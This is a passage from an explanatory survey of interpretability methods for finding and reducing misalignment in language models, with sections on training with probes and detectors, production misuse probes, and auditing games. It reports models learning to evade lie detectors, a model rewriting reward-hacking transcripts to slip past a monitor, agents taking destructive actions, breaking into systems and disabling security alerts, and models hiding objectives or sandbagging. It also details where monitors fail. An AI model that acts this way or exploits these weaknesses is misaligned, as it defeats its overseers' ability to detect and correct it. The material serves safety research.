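Developers can also reverse misalignment with more training, without reading any activations. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% or less after 120–140 examples (30–35 training steps of four examples each). The same number of steps on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%.

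Of the two repaired models, the one trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the unrelated examples had mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. A developer who tested the models only on the general questions could wrongly conclude that both were fixed. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour remained slightly above its original level even after 180 steps. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

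OpenAI later tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. It supplemented a model's normal reinforcement learning with a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and humility. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*.

### From features back to training data

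None of this yet identifies which training examples caused a fault. In OpenAI's experiments, the researchers had made the bad data themselves. A developer who didn't know the source would need to trace the feature back to the training data.

One way is to rank training examples by how they relate to the feature. Older methods, called influence functions, estimate how much each training example affected one answer. They take a lot of computation and tend to pick examples with similar wording rather than similar meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing the behaviour with a probe or SAE feature instead of a single answer.

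Vetter and colleagues tried to trace persona features back to pretraining. The makers of the four models they studied have not disclosed the pretraining data, so the researchers searched one million web documents from a public collection. The documents that most activated the harmful features were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably misalign them, but models did become misaligned when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material.

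The format or machine-written style of the examples must therefore matter as well as their subject. A developer who deleted every story about villains from its fine-tuning data might remove the wrong thing. However, the experiment doesn't show that such stories are harmless in pretraining. They could teach the model what a villain is like, and question-and-answer examples could later teach it to answer as one. Testing this would require pretraining a model without the stories.

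*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the character exists before the bad fine-tuning. It finds the relevant directions in a model before anyone has misaligned it, so the fine-tuning can't have created them.

### Faults that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's experiments were an easy case. They already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it with 44 questions and had a copy of the model from just before a short, narrow round of training. In part of the work, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without those questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list could have become suspicious without knowing about the misbehaviour. But real post-training is longer and covers many subjects, so the important features might be much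 harder to pick out.

The same research also found a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, for use in evaluations. This version sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. The researchers think this behaviour probably generalised from the model's training to comply with harmful requests, but they did not trace it to particular examples.

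OpenAI did trace a much less serious fault in its released models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why models from GPT-5.1 onwards kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

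OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers that mentioned creatures. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and OpenAI found many examples that mentioned creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own answers as training data reinforced the habit. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model not to mention goblins.

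The published account of this investigation mentions usage statistics, comparisons of outputs and searches of the data, but no reading of activations. Those methods were enough because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A tendency to mislead users has no keyword to search for, and a developer might not know which answers to compare.

Interpretability methods helped Anthropic find training examples linked to language switching in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* states that these examples caused the behaviour, though the published evidence doesn't include retraining.

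Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used retraining to address a fault in OLMo 2, a family of open models. The models had become more willing to answer dangerous requests when the user added harmless formatting instructions. This began during a stage of training that uses pairs of answers to teach a model which one people prefer. Goodfire computed the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the direction of the bad behaviour. It then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped which answer counted as preferred, and repeated that stage of training.

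Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, which is direct evidence that they contributed to it. Outside researchers could run this experiment because OLMo 2's training data and intermediate checkpoints are public.

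## Using internal signals to shape training

Goodfire removed bad examples from OLMo 2's training data after the fault had appeared. A developer can also use a model's activations earlier, to choose the training data or influence what the model learns from it. But the more directly training depends on an internal signal, the less the developer can trust that signal in a later audit.

### Screening data with persona vectors

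A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their software can compute one from just a written description of the trait.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes how a developer can screen data with such a vector. The developer measures how far the activations for each training answer differ from the model's own along the persona vector v:

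projection difference = (a_training − a_own) · v

Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is a toy model's sycophancy direction:

| Example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 1), score 5 | (4, −3), score 0 | 5 |
| B | (5, 3), score 5.4 | (6, 2), score 5.2 | 0.2 |

The training answer in B is slightly more sycophantic than the one in A. But the model already answers B's question that way, so training on B would change the model little, while training on A would change it a lot. According to the book, this kind of screening catches problems that conventional filters based on language models miss.

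Preference data already contains two answers to each prompt, so Goodfire compared the two. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced OLMo 2's compliance with disguised dangerous requests by 63%, and swapping the "better" and "worse" labels in those pairs reduced it by 78%. Many of the bad pairs were mislabelled, with the "better" answer complying with a harmful request and the "worse" one refusing. Ranking all 378,341 pairs cost about $30, compared with $500 for having a language model judge them.

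Screening works less well when no particular examples are to blame. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 7B gave a correct answer and then abandoned it when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preference pairs. Yet only 11 of about 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving up a correct answer. Using Goodfire's method to remove as many as 60,000 examples had only a weak effect.

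The researchers traced the problem to the models that had written the answers. In about half the data, a large Qwen model wrote every answer labeled better and a small one wrote every answer labeled worse. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. So each pair probably pushed the model slightly towards sycophancy, even if its text was about something else. An average over the whole dataset might reveal this push, but it would not show the developer which examples to remove. Testing the models that write the data would be more useful.

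### Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

Developers sometimes need training data despite its side effects. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) gives the example of teaching a model new facts. A new fact is much like a made-up one for the model, because the model would not have stated either before training. Training on new facts can therefore teach it to state things it is uncertain about.

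In preventive steering, the developer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. It may seem odd to add the trait the developer wants to avoid. But suppose the toy model has a hallucination score of 0 and would fit the new data best with a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 5. If the developer supplies it, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the score goes back to 0 when the developer removes the vector. In general,

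amount the weights learn = amount the data calls for − amount the developer adds.

Suppose fitting the fine-tuning data requires a trait at strength 5. If the developer adds only 3 by steering during training, the weights learn the other 2. If the developer subtracts 3 to suppress the trait, the weights have to learn 8. This may explain a result from Drake and Eberstadt, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When they steered a model away from a bad persona during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, although they ran each condition only once.

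Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Run-time steering strong enough to return hallucination to its original level reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventive steering also returned hallucination to its original level, but with 79% accuracy and no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model still missed about 15% of the new facts it would otherwise have answered correctly.

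When the researchers used preventive steering with harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their starting levels. This fits the equation, since adding a trait that isn't in the data should make the weights learn a negative amount of it. MMLU scores hardly changed.

But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has become more willing to help with dangerous requests. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked this on three open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with different steering strengths. The table gives the results at the highest strength. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

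| Model | Sycophancy score | Hallucination score | HarmBench compliance after hallucination training, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Training on the hallucination data seems to have made the models far more compliant with harmful requests, so much of the effect on refusals may have come from steering undoing that change.

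The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller but sometimes bad. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. The larger Qwen model complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in another test, up from 42%, but improved slightly in a third. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily get the wrong impression.

The traits also remained much stronger than in Chen and Arditi's experiment. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and used data chosen to teach the trait, whereas Tang and colleagues steered only one layer. Either difference could explain the gap. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences in their results may be noise.

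### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, also uses the unwanted direction, but removes it from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The later layers never receive the direction, so strengthening it can't improve the model's answers and training doesn't strengthen it. The model has to fit the data in some other way, which the developer hopes will generalise better.

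*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a version of this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, the researcher had the model read the same responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

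Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the persona directions throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When the researcher trained the model normally and removed the persona directions only while it was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%.

However, the model no longer learned the bad advice either, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to zero. That loss is harmless here, but a developer who uses this method wants the model to learn what the data teaches without the side effects. The experiment may only show that a model can't learn to act like a bad character if it can't represent one. A model trained on harmless data kept a perfect score under the same procedure, but this is weak evidence, according to the paper, because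 the score measures how aligned the answers are, not whether the model learned the task.

A penalty is a gentler alternative. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that grows when selected internal features move in the direction associated with misalignment:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (unwanted movement of the features)

The model can still use these features, but training penalises changes to them. With 42 features and a large penalty weight (λ), misalignment fell by about 95%, while performance on the narrow task rose by about 25%. This was the best of several variants, though. Penalising more features usually reduced both misalignment and how well the model learned the narrow task.

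### Rewarding a model according to its activations

A program can score a model's code by running tests on it, but checking every factual claim in a long answer takes a capable model with web search. In Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's researchers replaced most of this checking with probes. They used reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 12B:

1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them on the web.
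2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimated how well a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. Gemma's reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic.

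The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. At run time it wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose the best. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer errors in its original answers, 13 from fixing errors, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which made Gemma more accurate in the rest of its answer. Without the extra training, Gemma still reduced hallucinations by roughly 30% when it used the same monitor and left its corrections in the text. A large part of the benefit therefore came from running the monitor, and a developer who switched it off would keep only the 10 points.

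The trained model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were also similar, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. The main advantage was cost, since computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

### Whether the model improves or only satisfies the detector

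A model trained to satisfy a detector may learn the behaviour the developer wants, or it may learn unwanted behaviour that the detector misses. The second outcome is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The detector can lose its value even if the model doesn't learn sophisticated ways to evade it. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and a detector catches 90. If training eliminates exactly those 90, the model is much more honest, but the detector now finds nothing. It would also find nothing if the model had kept lying in ways the detector can't catch, so an auditor can no longer learn much from a clean result.

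In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They made 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on the activations for 5% of them. They then simulated people who prefer a convincing lie to the truth but punish a lie that the detector flags, scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

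If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t.

This is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if t is below one-third. Yet models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lied in more than 85% of their answers even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the original data. At that rate, indiscriminate lying would have earned less than telling the truth. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, and Cundy and Gleave confirmed that most of their lies went undetected.

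Three factors made honesty more likely: a better detector, a stronger penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, and less exploration during training. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a model trained with GRPO lied 8% of the time. DPO involves less exploration because it trains on a fixed set of answers, so it never tests which of the model's own lies would succeed. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy.

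Because of this danger, Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could change what Gemma wrote but not how the copy represented it. They think correcting errors was easier to learn than fooling the probes in their experiment, but that more training could change this. Freezing doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the activations of an unchanged model. A more important difference may be that their simulated labellers preferred lies, whereas Goodfire's setup rewarded a false claim only if the probes made a mistake.

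Both experiments also had a way to check results without the detector. Gemini could look up Gemma's claims, and Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were true. A developer using a probe to train away a hidden goal may have no such check. Rewards from activations are therefore easier to trust on tasks where they mainly save money than on tasks where developers have no other way to supervise the model.

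Developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. This helps if the detectors make different mistakes, but a second probe trained on the same examples and layer might miss the same lies. Cundy and Gleave also found that the original detector still scored many of the undetected lies higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

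FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* is more optimistic about the long term. It argues that detectors that stay reliable under pressure could become tools for producing alignment as well as checking it, but concedes that "the research is not there yet". Nobody knows whether larger models will make this easier. Cundy and Gleave, whose largest model had only 8 billion parameters, report that lie detectors get more accurate as models grow, but they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

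### Anthropic's policy and the models it releases

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against any monitoring of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. It had filtered some fine-tuning data using earlier models' chains of thought, and a technical error had let the code that computes rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Neither exception involved activations. Anthropic counts the filtering as an exception even though no model was rewarded for satisfying the filter, so screening data with a persona vector would raise a similar but milder concern.

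Anthropic acts on what its detectors find, using an approach it compares to the way machine-learning researchers divide their data. Monitoring and audits serve as a test set, which it never trains on. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that to develop a fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. For example, after staff saw Mythos Preview take destructive actions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, without trying to copy the situations in which it had occurred.

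The detectors still inform training, but through people who look for the cause of a problem. This is much slower than giving the model a score after every attempt, and an Anthropic experiment suggests that the difference matters. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that a training monitor would be less likely to flag them. The model never got a transcript below the threshold for a severe problem in one attempt, but it succeeded with about 40% of the hacks when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning. That monitor isn't a probe, but a probe used as a reward would give a model even more feedback.

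None of the four methods has a published result from the training of a released frontier model. Data screening has come closest, because Goodfire worked with the preference data used to train OLMo 2, though it retrained the model only as an experiment. Preventive steering, direction removal and activation-based rewards were tested on open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. FAR.AI wants developers to disclose more about how they detect and reduce deception during training. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's detector found no deception because the model is honest or because training had taught the model to evade the detector.

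## Monitoring deployed models with probes

After training, a developer can run a detector on every conversation without teaching the model to evade it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described doing this with probes. Their probes monitor for users seeking help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Developers have published much less about probes that detect misbehavior by the model itself.

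### The cost of watching every conversation

A developer could have a second language model read every conversation, but if that model is as capable as the first, this might double the cost of the service. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an estimate for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per number:

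2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. But the probe only works with the model whose activations it learned from, so developers must train a new one for each new model.

### Finding a short request in a long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. Long prompts were also a problem because the researchers trained the probes on short ones. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training on those as well would have cost 22 times as much.

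The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long and each token scores 5, while harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. If the prompt also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. If the prompt instead contains the same request and 900,000 tokens of harmless computer code, the average is −0.999 and the probe doesn't flag it. In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe of this kind missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones.

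An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count more, but this isn't enough in very long prompts. Even if each harmful token had 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens would have only 1.6% of the total weight in the long prompt. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

The researchers' MultiMax design doesn't average at all. It uses

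score = max(v₁·yⱼ) + max(v₂·yⱼ) + … + max(v_H·yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the activation for token j after a small network has processed it, and v₁ to v_H are learned directions. Each maximum is taken over all the tokens in the prompt, so harmless text can't dilute a high score.

But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause one 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A probe that used MultiMax in both training and testing missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts.

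For most of their further tests, the researchers chose a compromise that averages the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The real probe uses learned weights within each run, but a plain average illustrates the effect. If a stray harmless token scores 5 and the other nine tokens in its run score −1, the average is −0.4, which is too low to trigger the probe. Ten tokens from inside the harmful request still average 5.

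| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token averages (chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

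The overall error is a weighted average over several test sets. It counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in these results, although Kramár and colleagues write in places that their probes outperform the language models. Because the uncertainty is large, it is safer to say that the probes came close to Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower error than the chosen probe, at 2.38%, but was much more expensive to train.

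The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They kept two, both of which used something like MultiMax, although the search had started from an attention probe. The better one had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the chosen probe's.

### Performance against people who try to evade the probe

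Whether a probe or a language model misses fewer attacks depends on the kind of attack. On a set of known jailbreaks, the chosen probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When the harmful intent emerged over several turns, the probe missed 26.3% and Flash missed 13.5%. The probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be harder to recognise, missing 42.5% compared with Flash's 20.7%.

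Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A developer should therefore expect a probe like this to stop many ordinary attempts at misuse, but not a skilled person who keeps trying.

### Pairing a probe with a language model

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, so combining them can help. In Google DeepMind's version, the developer sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A prompted language model classifies the prompts in between.

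When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the system's cost depends almost entirely on how often it calls the language model. A version that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still had a lower error than Flash, although the error bars overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second stage at every cost level.

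These figures come from test sets. Google DeepMind reports that the findings informed the misuse probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's system, described by Cunningham and colleagues, reads the model's answer as well as the user's prompt. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the score gets too high, the system passes the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

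final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe that works while the model is still writing is hard to train, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that opening. Anthropic instead gives more weight to tokens with high harm scores, so the penalty is small for a low score on the opening and large for a confident false alarm. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token has less effect.

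### What Anthropic's system costs and refuses

The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues compared several later systems, including their own version of the original design:

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
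|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The system with the probe uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic compares this system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline. The two systems in the middle of the table refused slightly less often than the one with the probe, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute.

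In December 2025, Anthropic ran the probe system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Anthropic defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

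This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few for a reliable comparison. A 95% confidence interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6 vulnerabilities, or 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is above the 0.019 found for the oldest design. Skilled testers outside the paid programme had also broken the two-classifier system, although the paid testers found no attack on it that answered all eight questions in full detail.

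### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate probe mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A probe catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check then keeps 95% of the correct flags and rejects 99% of the false ones:

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are harmful |
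|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the probe | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second check | 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

The second check wrongly clears five harmful conversations but removes about 9,900 false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which is optimistic because a security lecturer's question that misleads the probe might well mislead a language model too. If the second check rejected only 90% of the false flags, about 1,000 would remain, and about 9% of the remaining flags would be correct.

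A probe and a text classifier may be closer to independent than two text classifiers are. Cunningham and colleagues ranked jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score, and the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a smaller text classifier's ranking did, although all three were trained on similar data. But this comparison used jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't establish that a probe's false alarms on harmless conversations are independent of a text classifier's.

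Google DeepMind's chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in testing, seven times the rate in the example. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce about 70,000 false alarms. At Anthropic's rates, 550,000 of the 10 million would go to the classifier and 5,000 would be refused. If only 100 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

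A developer may accept mistakes in one conversation in 2,000 if each one only denies a user a single answer, but it would need much better evidence to suspend an account. Even refusals can be a nuisance for people who work on sensitive subjects. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin for cybersecurity.

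### Detecting the model's own misalignment

Neither company's misuse probe was designed to detect a model sabotaging a user's code without being asked to. Google DeepMind's probe monitors only the input, so it can't detect what the model does next. Anthropic's probe monitors the output but was trained to detect dangerous information about weapons.

Training data is harder to collect and label for a probe that detects misalignment than for one that detects harmful requests. Experts can write harmful requests, or a language model can generate them from a set of rules, and a person can usually check the labels by reading the text. A misalignment probe needs examples of a model deceiving or sabotaging someone of its own accord. Developers have few confirmed cases, and a person reading the text may not be able to tell whether the model was deceptive or just mistaken.

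Severe cases can be very rare. After Claude's break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The search used the transcripts' text, not probes. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 481,000 harmless transcripts from the same collection. Four incidents are also far too few to train a probe or to estimate how often it misses such behaviour.

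Mild misbehaviour is more common than serious misbehaviour. Researchers can also create more examples by training a model to misbehave or telling it to lie, but a probe trained on instructed lies may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

Reward hacking is a more practical target because developers can often check whether a model solved a task or only passed the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. This could help developers catch cheating even if the signal doesn't show that the model knows it is cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of these probes would be valuable.

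### What the developers run and what they are building

None of the three large developers has published error rates for a probe that monitors a deployed model for misalignment. They mostly describe text-based monitoring or research.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of the team's main aims is to monitor misalignment that the model doesn't put into words, during both training and deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring that reviews the company's own use of its models afterwards, and classifiers that can block actions in internal deployments. Both can work from text, so these descriptions alone don't imply that either uses probes.

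Anthropic already uses internal signals to review audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. The score for evaluation awareness was 6 or higher in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. But cheema objects that Anthropic's wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common the awareness is. This review also happens after the model has acted, whereas a live monitor would have to work fast enough to stop the model.

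OpenAI has deployed a monitor that reads the chain of thought. In a passage quoted by Henry, the company claims that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, since the monitor was not running at the time. This kind of monitor also depends on models still writing down incriminating reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does less than its predecessor.

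OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. It monitors its staff's use of its models too. In one case it disclosed, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent treated the instruction as covering security alerts and disabled them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. It doesn't say that any of this monitoring uses activations.

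That may change, at least during training. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed an agreement with Goodfire in November 2026 under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of a production probe, but that probe is meant to detect misuse. Its interpretability team had turned to more practical problems by the time it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and its research directions also include using probes to prevent seriously misaligned actions. Kramár and colleagues call training probes on a model's outputs an important next step. They have not yet tested whether a probe can raise an alarm partway through a response, which it would need to do to stop a harmful action in time.

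## Testing the tools and weighing their evidence

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model has no hidden fault or the auditors missed one. To learn how often auditors miss faults, researchers build a "model organism", a model trained to have a known fault, and ask people or AI agents who don't know what the fault is to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models. (A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.) Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate,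 and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second, the researchers taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom, and to win the game must discover that the model adds chocolate because it believes a reward model will score the recipe higher for it.

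Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result shows that a developer's access helps, but not which part of that access helps. A team could find the invented paper by searching the training data for "reward model", without reading any activations.

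In another game that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But such games are hard to repeat, because human auditors can't play again once they know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

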